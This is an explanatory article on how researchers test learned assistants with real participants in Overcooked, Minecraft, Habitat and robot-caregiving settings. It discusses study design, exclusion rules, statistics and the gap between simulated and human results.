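# Testing learned assistants with real people: study protocols in Overcooked, Minecraft, Habitat and robot caregiving

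## What a test with real people adds

A learned assistant is a program or robot trained to help a person with a task, such as cooking in a video game, building a house out of blocks, tidying a room or drinking from a cup. It learns from recorded examples or by trial and error. Trial and error takes far more attempts than any person would sit through, so researchers usually train the assistant with a proxy partner, a program that stands in for the person. They often use the same kind of program to score the finished assistant. In a human-in-the-loop evaluation, a participant (a real person) replaces the program and acts alongside the assistant while it runs.

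Scores from tests with simulated people can differ greatly from scores with real people. Erickson, Gu and Kemp (2020), in *Assistive VR Gym*, trained two sets of control programs for robots that feed people, give them water, scratch an itch or wash an arm. With simulated people, the two sets earned similar rewards and succeeded about equally often. With eight participants in virtual reality, the first set performed poorly and the second significantly better. The first set did poorly because it was trained with simulated bodies that had one fixed height per sex and never varied at the waist. The simulated scores did not show this problem. Members of the laboratory discovered it when they put on the headset and the robots failed to bring their tools any closer to them.

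### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the problem of helping someone a mathematical form that most researchers now call the assistance game. It has two players, a person and an assistant, and one reward that both receive:

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

In this setup, s is the state of the world, a_H is the person's action, a_R is the assistant's action, and θ (theta) is what the person wants. The starting state and θ are drawn at random before play begins. Only the person sees θ, though both know how likely each possible θ was. At each step, both act, see each other's action and receive the same reward R, and then the state changes. The best pair of strategies is the one with the largest expected total of R, where later rewards usually count for a little less.

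Because the reward depends on the true θ, the assistant benefits from learning what the person wants, and the person benefits from helping it learn. In an example from the same paper, a person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. Someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that started with no idea of θ and took the two staples as a plain sign of preference would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person gave up 0.02 by making one of each, the robot could infer that the two were nearly equal in value. It would then make 50 of each, worth 50, which is about 4 more than the 90 staples.

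A person who knows that an assistant is watching has reason to act differently from a person alone, so recordings of solo work are an incomplete guide to what people do with help. The assistant can also misread what people do. In the version of the game in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the robot holds a probability for each candidate goal and revises it after each human action. How much an action should shift those probabilities depends on the whole strategy assumed in the robot's model of the person. If that assumption is wrong, the robot will draw wrong conclusions from sensible actions. A real participant can expose this mistake, but a proxy partner built on the same assumption cannot.

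### Known goals and hidden goals

Many of the tasks in this field have no secret θ. In the standard research version of Overcooked, which Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) introduced in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and serve it for 20 points. Both players see the whole kitchen and know what earns points. The rearrangement task of Puig, Undersander and colleagues (2023), in *Habitat 3.0*, a simulator of homes with robots and people, is similar because the robot receives the coordinates of two objects and of the places where they belong. It does not receive the person's actions or intentions, so it has to work out which object the person is going for and when to get out of the way.

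A hidden goal is one that the participant can see and the assistant has to infer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a game with a hidden goal on top of Minecraft, the block-building video game. The goal, θ, is the plan of a house on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 cells. Correctly placing or removing a block earns one point, and doing so incorrectly loses one. There are more than 10^400 possible plans, while earlier experiments with assistance games had fewer than 20 goals.

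Hiding the plan from the assistant makes the problem much harder. PPO, a widely used trial-and-error training method, easily produced agents that could build a house from a known plan. When the plan was hidden, the basic PPO assistant contributed nothing on average in tests with a simulated builder. Laidlaw and colleagues attribute this to a noisy reward, since most of the assistant's placements early in training are wrong and it learns to leave the blocks alone. The pair still finished about 72% of the plan, compared with 71% for the simulated builder alone. The assistant would have looked tolerable from the joint score alone, which is one good reason to include a solo condition, in which the participant does the task unaided.

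Whether the assistant knows the goal also determines what each side may see during a study. If the goal is known, the experimenter can show both sides the same kitchen or the same list of objects. If it is hidden, only the participant may see it. Laidlaw and colleagues showed participants the plan as translucent blocks over the ordinary Minecraft view and removed it from the assistant's input. They also recorded an experienced player helping others, to use as training data. They hid the plan from that player too and allowed no communication other than the players' actions, since even one chat message, such as "the roof is red", would have revealed part of the plan and changed what was being tested. Participants did not know which assistant they had or whether the assistants differed.

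Some recent cooking games hide information from the players. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, restricted what each cook can see and added recipes that only some players can read. In the burrito-making study of *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), participants saw only the part of the kitchen around their own character, and their AI partners were identified only by anonymous labels. Before attributing a low score in such a study to the participant or the assistant, a reader has to check what information each of them had.

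### Why practice with copies does not carry over to people

The easiest way to train an agent for two players is self-play, in which copies of the agent play both parts. Self-play and related methods have produced programs that beat experts at Go and StarCraft without playing against people during training. Carroll and colleagues used two very small games to explain why this success does not necessarily extend to helping people.

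In the competitive game, the agent chooses left or right, and then a human opponent chooses. The agent assumes the opponent will always make the most damaging reply, so it goes right, where the worst it can get is 3. The opponent blunders, and the agent gets 7. In the second game, both players receive the same payoff. The agent assumes its partner will always make the best reply, so it goes left, where both could earn 8. The partner picks the other branch, and both get 1, the worst outcome in the game. The agent wrongly assumed in both games that the human would play perfectly, but this hurt it only when the human was a partner.

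Even two players who make no mistakes can fail together if they have settled on different habits. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine and score 1 point with their own copies, but agents from separate training runs can settle on different levers and then score nothing together. Strangers who choose at random among the nine match one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. They would do better to choose the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that differs from the rest, but self-play never learns to choose it.

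Hu and colleagues called the general problem zero-shot coordination, which means working with a partner never met in training, with no time to practise together. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) proposes to fix the same failure by letting each agent read where its partner is attending.

Clashing habits may explain only part of the failure in Overcooked. Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents separately in each of the five standard kitchens. In Counter Circuit, one of these kitchens, the agents averaged 163 points with their own copies and 59 with one another. The researchers then repeated the training from a wider variety of starting positions, still pairing agents only with their own copies, and the averages became 184 and 140. Most of the original gap had therefore come from agents failing in situations they had never seen. A person constantly produces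 such situations, for instance by leaving plates on several counters, and the agents from the first round of training might then stand in a corner or pick up and put down the same onion. A good score with participants in standard Overcooked is thus decent evidence that an assistant copes with unfamiliar situations, but much weaker evidence that it can work out what its partner knows or wants.

One remedy is to bring human habits into training. Behaviour cloning trains a model to imitate people by predicting what they did in recorded play, and the model can then stand in for a human partner. Carroll and colleagues trained one agent with such a model and compared it with agents trained only with other agents. Sixty participants each played with one of the agents. The agent trained with the human model scored higher in three of the five kitchens and about the same as the best rival in the other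 two. The pattern was the same in simulation, but the advantage was smaller with real people. The researchers suspect that people learned the rival agents' peculiarities during play and worked around them, which the imitation model could not do. In such a study, participants start learning how the assistant behaves from the first minute, although it has no previous experience with them.

This adaptability can also make simulated scores too pessimistic. In the Habitat study, an assistant trained with a single simulated partner completed about half of its episodes with unfamiliar simulated partners. With real people it completed every episode, because they stepped aside or changed plan once they saw what the robot was doing. In the caregiving study, the simulated results were too optimistic, because a serious fault did not appear in simulation. No fixed correction can therefore turn a simulated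 score into the score with real people.

People may also change how the team divides the work without changing its overall performance. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), which presents software for running multiplayer experiments in a browser, includes an Overcooked study in which participants tended to take over delivering dishes and leave the onions to the AI partner. The team's overall performance did not visibly change, so recording only points would not have revealed this shift.

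### The four settings and the order of work

The settings differ most in what participants must physically do. The tasks in this table come from studies by Carroll, Laidlaw, Puig, Erickson and their colleagues. The last column lists problems that those studies reported or guarded against, along with some ordinary laboratory precautions.

| Setting | What the participant does | Device | What can go wrong for the participant |
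|---|---|---|---|
| Overcooked | Cooks and serves soup in a shared kitchen | Web browser and keyboard | Frustration with a partner that blocks the way |
| Minecraft | Builds a house from a plan that the assistant cannot see | Keyboard and mouse | Extra work to undo wrong blocks; fatigue from repeated building |
| Habitat | Moves objects to their places in a simulated home with a robot | Mouse and keyboard, or a virtual-reality headset | On-screen collisions; nausea in a headset |
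| Robot caregiving | Receives food, water, scratching or washing, seated in a wheelchair or lying in bed | Headset and two hand controllers; later a physical robot | Nausea or, for people with epilepsy, a seizure in the headset; excessive force or spills from a physical robot |

Puig and colleagues argue for starting in simulation because tests on hardware raise safety concerns, are expensive, do not scale and are hard to standardise. Erickson and colleagues treat virtual reality as a step towards real assistance, since a virtual arm cannot hurt anyone. They still excluded people diagnosed with epilepsy.

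The planning of a study then goes in this order, because each decision limits the next:

1. Pick the setting, down to the particular kitchen, house or care task. Decide here whether the goal is hidden and write down what each side may see. In the Overcooked kitchen called Forced Coordination, for example, neither player can serve a dish without the other, so a solo condition is impossible there.

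2. Fix the comparisons and the number of participants. An assistant may have to beat the person alone, another assistant or a skilled human helper, and each of these answers a different question. Published studies in these settings range from the eight participants of the caregiving study to the 73 in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), who each played Overcooked with six different agents.

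3. Choose the measures before anyone plays. The software can log points, steps, collisions and who did which part of the work, while only the participants can report whether the assistant was in their way or seemed to understand them.

4. Run the same assistants on the same task with proxy partners, and set the two groups of scores side by side. The order of the assistants and the size of the differences need separate checks. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), a study of Overcooked agents with 40 participants, teams of a person and an agent generally scored below teams of two agents, which the paper attributes to the participants' uneven experience of the game.

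## Running a browser study with Overcooked

Overcooked is the easiest of the four settings to test with many people. Participants need a browser, a keyboard and about half an hour, and researchers can recruit them through a website that pays people for small online tasks. But nobody watches them play, so researchers have to work out from the recordings whether participants understood the controls, kept playing and tried to cook.

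### The study of 2019

Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 participants, aged 20 to 59, through the crowdsourcing website Amazon Mechanical Turk. The study had a between-subjects design, so each participant played with only one of three agents. The first agent had learned by self-play. The second had learned by population-based training, in which several agents practise with one another and altered copies of the best ones replace the worst. The third had practised with the imitation model of human players. Every participant played all five kitchens in the same order, in games of 400 time steps, and the researchers measured the team's average reward per game.

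The researchers tested whether the agents' scores differed using an analysis of variance, which compares the variation between agents with the variation left over after allowing for differences between kitchens and players. The ratio of the two was F(2,224) = 6.49, and the probability of a ratio at least this large if the agents were equally good was below 1% (p < .01). In follow-up comparisons, the agent trained with the human model scored higher than the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population-trained agent (p < .01). In some kitchens, its teams also scored significantly higher than two people playing together.

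Carroll and colleagues guessed from the recordings why the other two agents did worse. In Asymmetric Advantages, a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agent used only the upper pot. Participants used both, so the agent often stood waiting for soup at the upper pot while the participant filled the lower one. In Coordination Ring, where the cooks have to walk around each other, the self-play and population-trained agents usually moved in only one direction for each part of the task. They kept bumping into the participant until the participant gave way.

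These results leave out 41 games, about one in seven of the 300 that sixty people playing five kitchens would produce. Carroll and colleagues reviewed the recordings by hand and removed games that ended early or in which the participant did nothing, mostly watched the agent or got in its way. Participants knew that their partner was an AI, and the researchers suspected that some of them wanted to "push the boundaries" and see where it would fail. The removals were spread fairly evenly across the agents, with 15 games for the population-trained agent, 11 for the self-play agent and 15 for the agent trained with the human model.

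When the researchers repeated the analysis with the excluded uncooperative games added back, F fell to 4.10 and the lead over the self-play agent was no longer significant at the .05 level (p = .06). The lead over the population-trained agent held (p < .01). The paper also reports p < .01 for this analysis overall, but an F of 4.10 with 2 and 250 degrees of freedom corresponds to a p of about .018. The evidence that practice with a human model beats self-play is therefore weaker if people who obstruct the agent count as users. Excluding them is reasonable in a study of how an assistant does with willing partners, but someone about to release an assistant to the public should probably include them.

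The simulated and human scores in this paper come from slightly different agents. After the study, the researchers improved the training settings and updated the simulations, but they did not repeat the study.

### The game, the participants and the warm-up

A new study can use existing software. Carroll and colleagues published their game, and *PECAN* (Lou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) released a version meant for studies with people. *CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) adapted a public testing platform so that a participant could play several rounds in a row with the same agent. A researcher should check that the software supports this before choosing a design.

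Lag is the main technical risk. Later studies ran the game at about five steps per second, which leaves 200 milliseconds for each step. The agent's computation uses little of that time. Wang and colleagues measured 2.41 milliseconds per step for the slowest of the four agents in their study. A slow connection to a distant server is a more likely cause of delay, and running both the game and the agent on the participant's computer avoids it. In a recording, lag can look like clumsiness because the character walks past the pot and has to come back. Logging the clock time of every key press and every step helps tell them apart. If a round of 300 steps took 75 seconds instead of 60, something was wrong with the connection or the computer, and the score is not a fair measure of the player or the agent.

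Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) recruited participants through Prolific, a website similar to Mechanical Turk, for *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, as did Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025) for *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*. Others have recruited at a university. Both Prolific studies and the study by Wang and colleagues went through ethical review, which has to happen before recruitment begins.

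Lou and colleagues printed the statement their participants signed, which is a useful model for a consent form. It covers the study's purpose, the session's steps and length, the risks, the pay and how the researchers may publish the results. It also requires special permission to use any photograph or recording that would identify a participant. Each participant earned 100 yuan, and the five highest scorers earned another 100. Carroll and colleagues do not report what they paid, so it is hard to judge how much incentive their participants had to score well.

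A bonus gives people a reason to play seriously. But if it depends on the team's score in a between-subjects study, people assigned a good assistant are more likely to earn it. Ranking participants only against others with the same assistant would be fairer.

The game has six actions: moving in four directions, waiting and "interact". Interact picks up, puts down or serves an item, depending on what the character is facing, and a beginner can easily face the wrong way. Strouse and colleagues gave participants written instructions and a short tutorial that led them through preparing a dish. Lou and colleagues put theirs in a demonstration kitchen with a dummy partner, which lets people learn the keys before they start learning how the tested assistants behave.

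Carroll and colleagues report no warm-up, so the first kitchen probably served as practice. This did not favour any agent, because all three groups played the kitchens in the same order. But it makes the kitchens hard to compare, since people had more experience by the time they reached the last one.

The warm-up can end with a simple test in which the participant delivers one soup without help. Someone who keeps pressing "interact" at empty floor has probably not understood the controls, and it is better to give them more instruction then than to exclude them later.

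### How many agents each person meets

In the 2019 study, an agent would have looked better if its group happened to include better players. Strouse and colleagues addressed this with a within-subjects design. Each of their 114 participants played with agents from every training method under comparison, in 20 one-minute rounds with a random sequence of partners and kitchens, so a skilled player contributed to the scores of all the methods. The design also let the researchers ask participants, after every second round, which of their last two partners they preferred.

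Their own method, Fictitious Co-Play, uses no recordings of people. It trains a set of partners by self-play, each from a different random start, and saves copies of them at several stages of training. The assistant then practises with all these copies, including the clumsy early ones. With participants, it delivered more dishes on average than any of the other assistants tested (p < .001 for each). One of those had practised with an imitation model of people, like the winning agent of 2019, and it again beat self-play. The earlier finding therefore held up, but human recordings were not necessary for a good result. A version of the Fictitious Co-Play assistant that practised without the clumsy early partners did significantly worse with participants (p < .001).

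Chaudhary and colleagues also had each participant play with every agent, but for only one round each. The 40 participants played with the six agents in random order. The researchers used only the two most complex kitchens because they wanted tasks that allow many strategies. In Counter Circuit, the cooks do best by passing onions over a counter. In Multi-Strategy Counter, they can cook with onions or tomatoes, so the assistant also has to adapt to the participant's choice of ingredients.

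The method tested in this study looks for the assistant's weaknesses by searching for practice partners that do well with copies of themselves but badly with the assistant. It searches only among partners produced by a model of cooperative play, a restriction meant to keep out partners that sabotage the game. The strongest earlier method, from *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), takes practice partners from the same kind of model without searching for difficult ones.

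In Multi-Strategy Counter, the new agent scored 38% higher with people than the previous best. In Counter Circuit, the difference between the two was not significant (p = .349). Chaudhary and colleagues suggest that both agents were close to the best possible score there, so even one of the two hardest kitchens may have become too easy to separate the best agents. They call the two agents statistically equivalent in this kitchen, but a non-significant difference does not establish equivalence, particularly in a small sample. The study's 240 rounds would come to about 20 for each agent in each kitchen if divided evenly, but the paper does not say how they were divided. Some of the reported p-values are as small as 10^-181, which so few rounds could hardly produce, so the tests may have counted smaller units, such as single time steps.

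### Rounds in a row with the same agent

Single rounds in random order suit an agent that behaves the same way with everyone, but they disadvantage one that learns about its partner from round to round, because the partner moves on to another agent before it can use what it has learned. At the start of each round, PECAN's agent, for example, uses the earlier rounds to classify its partner's skill as low, medium or high, and then plays accordingly.

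Lou and colleagues therefore needed longer sessions. They asked 15 participants to play eight one-minute rounds in each of the five kitchens, with a rest after each kitchen. The sessions were apparently supervised, since the instructions have participants test the equipment and adjust their seat height and distance from the screen. The statement gives the total session length as about 40 minutes, but the rounds alone take 40 minutes, so the practice, rests and questionnaire must have made it longer. Anyone who copies this protocol should plan for sessions of about an hour and pay participants for that time.

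PECAN's agent had the highest average score with people, but Lou and colleagues tested only one rival with the same participants, an agent trained with a deliberately varied population of partners. They took the other rivals' scores with people from an earlier paper and argued that the results were comparable because the procedure was the same. However, one group of participants may have been better players than the other. The comparison with the rival in the same study is therefore stronger evidence, although the researchers give no significance test for it.

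The problem with the two pots persisted in the same study. In Asymmetric Advantages, the rival took 89% of its soups from one pot and served 6.75 dishes, while PECAN's agent took 57% from that pot and served 12.25. Strouse and colleagues had also found that their best agent divided its work between the pots about as evenly as people did, while the weaker agents strongly preferred one. Pot use is worth logging in any kitchen with two pots because it can explain an otherwise puzzling low score.

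Wang and colleagues designed their study to test adaptation. CooT's agent keeps a record of the last five rounds and uses it to predict what an ideal partner for that player would do next. Each of the 36 participants played eight consecutive rounds with each of four agents, all in Coordination Ring. A round lasted 200 steps, or 40 seconds, and the session took about 30 minutes. The order of the agents was random, and neither the participants nor the experimenters knew which agent was playing. The agents differed on screen only in colour.

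CooT's agent earned 63.5 points per round on average (±9.5), ahead of the agent trained with a varied population (53.0 ± 5.1), a behaviour-cloned agent (51.0 ± 3.8) and an agent trained with partners that had hidden preferences (40.5 ± 5.2). Half of the participants chose it as the best partner. A soup is worth 20 points, so its lead over the second-best agent was about half a soup per round. The two agents' ± ranges overlap, and the paper reports no significance test. Short rounds make small differences harder to detect, since a team delivers only two or three soups in 40 seconds and gets no points for a soup still in the pot when time runs out.

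Averaging over eight rounds also hides the improvement the study was meant to measure. With simulated partners, CooT's agent kept improving over roughly the first 15 rounds, but participants played only eight. A study of an adaptive assistant should report each round's score separately and run long enough for the scores to level off. The other agents need the same number of consecutive rounds, because participants improve too.

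### Deciding which games to leave out

Online studies usually lose some data. In *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023), for example, 148 people took part and 130 valid entries remained. It is safest to write the exclusion rules before anyone plays and to apply them without knowing which assistant each person played with.

A low score is a poor reason to exclude a game from a comparison of assistants, because this would remove the worst games of the worst assistant and make it look better than it was. Carroll and colleagues did remove low-scoring games from their recordings of people playing in pairs, with a cutoff at roughly what one person could have earned alone. That was reasonable because they wanted competent examples for the imitation model and were not comparing assistants.

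A rule that excludes idle players based on movement would also exclude ordinary players, who spend much of the game waiting for soup or for the other cook to get out of the way. Strouse and colleagues found that people rarely move in this game, and even their best agent moved in only 35% of the steps. A long stretch without any key press while a finished soup sits in the pot is better evidence that the person has left the keyboard.

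Dropouts show up as recordings that are too short, and the researcher should count them separately for each assistant. If one assistant is so frustrating that a third of its participants close the browser, the people who remain in a between-subjects study are the patient ones, and their average score may look good. If every participant plays with every assistant, someone who leaves early has no scores for the later ones, but a random order at least spreads these gaps across the assistants.

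Uncooperative play is the most difficult case, since the assistant may have caused it. A participant whose path is repeatedly blocked may start blocking back. Others are just curious. One participant in Wang and colleagues' study wrote of CooT's agent, "If I stole his soup, he would freak out and do nothing". This participant had found a real weakness, and a strict rule excluding uncooperative games would have removed the evidence. It seems best to report the results both with and without such games, as Carroll and colleagues did.

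### What these participants can stand for

Participants in these studies have little time to get to know each assistant. The table gives the time each participant spent with one assistant, calculated from the number and length of the rounds, assuming that the 2019 study ran at five steps per second, as later studies did.

| Study | Participants | Agents per participant | Play with each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
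| Carroll and colleagues | 60, Mechanical Turk | One of three | About 7 minutes |
| Strouse and colleagues | 114, Prolific | All five | About 4 minutes |
| Lou and colleagues | 15, apparently supervised | Probably both agents tested | About 20 minutes if evenly divided |
| Chaudhary and colleagues | 40, Prolific | All six | One round |
| Wang and colleagues | 36 | All four | About 5 minutes |

A few minutes of play is a fair test of zero-shot coordination, but it is less informative about an assistant that someone will use every day. The ranking of two assistants could change as people get used to them. In *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, one agent did well with people because it always went round the kitchen counterclockwise, so they could easily adapt to it. None of the five studies in the table reports a second session. Inviting the same participants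 back a week later would be a cheap way to test whether the results last.

Most participants are also new to the game. Of the 130 people with valid entries in that study, 70 had never played Overcooked and only seven considered themselves experts. In the study by Wang and colleagues, seven of the 36 had played it before. Beginners are the right participants for testing an assistant that has to help newcomers, but skilled players may need different behavior, such as staying out of their way. A single question about experience beforehand lets the researcher look at the two groups separately.

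The lack of experience also matters for claims that an agent has reached human level. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) tested four agents with 25 people in Coordination Ring. Participants averaged 3.68 with the best agent and 3.25 with an expert human partner (p = .045). This is an impressive result for a partner that people have just met, but it does not show that the agent would do better than an expert who had played with the same person for a week.

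Sarkar and colleagues also examined their participants' playing styles. Twenty of the 25 mostly played in one style, three in a second and two in a third, and nobody kept to one style all the time. The average score for such a group mainly reflects how well an assistant works with the most common style. An assistant could fail completely with the two people who favored the third style and still get a good average, so the researcher should also look at individual participants' scores.

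Finally, participants have little at stake, because they lose nothing if a soup is ruined and a collision on the screen can't hurt them. They may therefore put up with an assistant that they would not accept in their own kitchen, or provoke it in ways they would not try with a heavy robot arm. A bonus makes the score matter more to them, but it cannot make them as cautious as they would be around a machine that could injure them.

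## Running a building study with Minecraft players

A building study with a hidden goal needs houses that no assistant has seen and a way to show each one only to the participant. Laidlaw and colleagues solved both problems in their study of AssistanceZero, and others can copy most of their procedure.

### The game and the houses

Minecraft runs too slowly for training by trial and error, so Laidlaw and colleagues wrote a simplified simulator of its building rules that can run about 100 times as fast. For sessions with people, they connected the simulator to the real game through a customised version of Malmo, a Microsoft add-on for running AI experiments in Minecraft. When the participant places a block in Minecraft, the software makes the same change in the simulator. The assistant then chooses its action in the simulator, where it was trained, and the software carries it out in Minecraft.

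This connection can fail. If the software misses a block, the assistant's version of the house no longer matches the one on the participant's screen, and its next actions will look foolish. A researcher using this set-up should save both versions every few seconds and check that they match before scoring the session.

The houses came from an earlier project, CraftAssist, in which people built any house they liked. Laidlaw and colleagues shrank the larger ones to fit within 9 by 8 by 8 blocks and kept some out of training for testing. None of the assistants, including the human one, had seen the participants' houses before. Houses designed by people make the test more realistic than random shapes would, since an assistant can reasonably expect level walls and closed roofs. But participants were given a house to build, so the study did not test whether an assistant can cope when someone building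 their own house changes their mind halfway through.

Both players had unlimited blocks. The simulator also has a version in which players must collect blocks first, but there an assistant could help just by fetching materials, without knowing anything about the house. With unlimited blocks, the test is harder for the assistant and better measures whether it understands the goal.

The translucent blueprint had three display settings: the whole blueprint, only the blocks that the participant could place at that moment, or no blueprint. Logging which setting people use would be useful, because someone who builds from memory with the blueprint off will make mistakes that are unrelated to the assistant.

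### The session

Sixteen people took part, each with a different house, and each received a 20-dollar gift card. The session went as follows:

1. The participant answered questions about age, gender and gaming experience. Separate questions covered Minecraft, other 3D first-person games and video games in general, which helps to distinguish people who do not know Minecraft from people who have trouble steering in any 3D game.
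2. The participant read a guide to the rules, the controls and the blueprint display.
3. The participant built the house alone for practice.
4. The participant built the same house four more times: alone, with an imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human player. The order was random, and a Latin square (a scheme that puts each condition in each position equally often) balanced the effects of practice.
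5. After each of these four builds, the participant filled in a survey.

The imitation-trained assistant first learned to predict a simulated builder's actions in 10,000 games without seeing the plan. Laidlaw and colleagues then trained it further to copy a human expert who had helped other people build. AssistanceZero learned by trial and error with a simulated builder. It predicts which block belongs in each cell of the grid and what the builder will do next, and during training it used these predictions to plan its actions.

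The study was single-blind, so the experimenters could know which assistant was playing but the participants could not. Some participants may still have recognised the human assistant from the way he moved. Asking participants at the end which assistant, if any, seemed to be a person would show how well the blinding worked.

On average, people building alone had completed 80% of a house after 10 minutes and 95% after 20. At that pace, five builds would take about 100 minutes, and a payment of 20 dollars would come to 12 dollars an hour, or less with the guide and surveys included. Builds should get faster with practice and help, but a researcher should still plan for two hours and schedule breaks.

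### What participants rated

The survey had ten items, each answered on a scale from 1 to 5. In the first two, participants rated their own performance and the assistant's helpfulness. The other eight were Likert items, which asked how much participants agreed with a statement. The left column paraphrases the survey by Laidlaw and colleagues, and the right column gives a possible use for each answer.

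| Item | What the answer can help to tell |
|---|---|
| My own performance | Whether people felt they did better with help; the only item that also makes sense after building alone |
| The assistant's overall helpfulness; the assistant was helpful overall | Whether answers are consistent, since this is nearly the same question twice |
| I wanted it to place and break more; I wanted it to place and break less | Whether a poor assistant did too little or too much |
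| I could predict what it was going to do | Whether the participant could plan around it |
| It understood my intentions; it could predict the house well | Whether it seemed to follow the next step, the whole plan or both |
| It learned from its mistakes | How it responded to corrections |
| I preferred building with it to building alone | Whether the help was worth having |

Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 ± 0.4 on average, the imitation-trained assistant's at 1.7 ± 0.3 and the human expert's at 4.0 ± 0.5. The ± values give 90% confidence intervals; the more common 95% intervals would be about a fifth wider. AssistanceZero clearly outscored the imitation-trained assistant, but its average was close to the middle of the scale. Laidlaw and colleagues call AssistanceZero "nearly as helpful" as the expert in one passage and call the gap "sizeable" in another. A difference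 of 0.9 on a scale with four points between its ends seems closer to "sizeable".

In their comments, participants praised how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. In one example, the assistant built the walls one block too high. The participant broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant removed the rest. Participants said the imitation-trained assistant did not help at all.

This low rating is weak evidence about imitation in general, because the researchers had only nine recorded games in which an expert helped someone. The imitation-trained assistant built very little even with a simulated builder, so it was easy for AssistanceZero to beat. The comparisons with building alone and with the human expert are better evidence of how good AssistanceZero is.

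### How much work it saved

For a more objective measure, Laidlaw and colleagues counted the blocks each participant placed and broke to finish the house with each assistant, then divided this by the count when the same person built alone. Participants needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone (p < .05). The paper shows the size of the reduction only in a chart, with a scale marked from −40% to +20%, and doesn't give the number. The same assistant reduced a simulated builder's actions by about 27%, but the figure for people could be quite different. A repeat of the study should report the average saving with its confidence interval, because a p-value doesn't show how large the saving was.

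The test was one-sided, so it could detect only a reduction. A two-sided test could also detect an increase, but it needs stronger evidence to reach the same threshold. For example, a one-sided p of .04 would usually be .08 in a two-sided test. A two-sided test would be better in a new study, because an assistant that puts blocks in the wrong places can easily create extra work.

Dividing by the solo count adjusts for the size of the house and for how carefully the person builds. It also makes every result depend on a single solo build. Suppose someone needs 200 actions alone and 160 with an assistant, a saving of 20%. If they had misread the blueprint in the solo build and needed 230 actions, the saving would appear to be about 30%, and the other two assistants would look better too. Counting two solo builds per participant would reduce this problem but lengthen an already long session.

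The count also leaves out walking, waiting and looking around. Laidlaw and colleagues note that more than half of an assistant's actions are usually movement, and participants probably spend a lot of time moving too. A participant who stands aside while the assistant finishes a wall saves actions but may not save any time, and one who has to keep walking around the assistant loses time without adding to the count. The time taken to finish the house would capture both cases, and the software can record it easily.

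### One expert and one house

The human expert was one person, Micah Carroll, according to the paper's acknowledgements. He was the first author of the 2019 Overcooked study and not an author of the Minecraft paper, but he knew this field well and had probably thought more than most players about how to help someone whose goal he could not see. The interval of ± 0.5 around his rating reflects differences between participants, not between human helpers. Another experienced player might have received a 3.3 or a 4.6. The study therefore compares AssistanceZero with this one helper, and a claim about human experts in general would need several of them, each working with some of the participants.

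The expert could also have improved during the study. Each house was new to him, but by his last session he would have helped to build about 15 others from the same collection. AssistanceZero had far more practice in simulation, so the comparison was hardly unfair to it. Still, a researcher should check whether ratings of the human helper rise over the study.

Because participants build the same house five times, no assistant can look better just by being tested on an easier house. By the last build, however, participants have finished the house four times and may hardly need the blueprint. Balancing the order keeps this familiarity from favouring one condition on average, but the study still mostly measures help with a familiar house. People may hesitate more when they first build a new house, which would give the assistant more time to help but less information about the plan.

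Using a different house for each build would be closer to ordinary play, but the houses would have to be similar in difficulty and each appear equally often in every condition. With only 16 participants, the remaining differences between houses could easily hide a moderate effect, so repeating the same house seems better for a first comparison of assistants. A follow-up could test whether the best assistant still helps players build new houses.

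### When ratings and results disagree

Participants can rate an assistant highly for reasons that have little to do with how much work it saves them. They liked that the assistant removed the extra blocks after building the walls too high, although this partly fixed a problem it had caused itself. An assistant that built the walls correctly would have saved them more work but might have seemed less clever.

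People's impressions of an AI's skill can also differ from its results. In *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (2026), 15 participants played against three kinds of AI opponents. The opponent with the lowest ratings, including for skill, won 13.3% of its 90 games, while one with better ratings won only 1.1% of its 90. The study tested opponents rather than assistants, so the result does not transfer directly.

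A study with a hidden goal therefore needs both measures, and the researcher should choose which is the main result in advance. The time or number of actions would be the main result for an assistant meant to save labour, but players' preference for building with the assistant over building alone seems more relevant if it is meant to be pleasant company.

### IGLU: people who give instructions

Other Minecraft research uses people in different roles. IGLU, a competition held in 2021 and 2022, tested agents that build from instructions in ordinary language. An "architect" describes a structure, and a "builder" places the blocks. According to *IDAT* (2024), which presents data and software based on the competition, the architect can watch the builder work, and the builder can ask for clarification.

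The simplest score is the Hamming distance, the number of cells in which the finished structure differs from the target. Laidlaw and colleagues counted the actions needed to correct the structure. A block of the wrong colour adds one to the Hamming distance but two to their count, because a player has to break it and then place the right one. For "silent" builders, which cannot ask questions, *Interactive Grounded Language Understanding in a Collaborative Environment* (2022) describes a more lenient comparison that allows the agent to build the structure anywhere in the building zone and to rotate it. This makes sense if the instructions do not specify a location, but in a shared house, a perfect wall one block away from its planned place would be a serious mistake.

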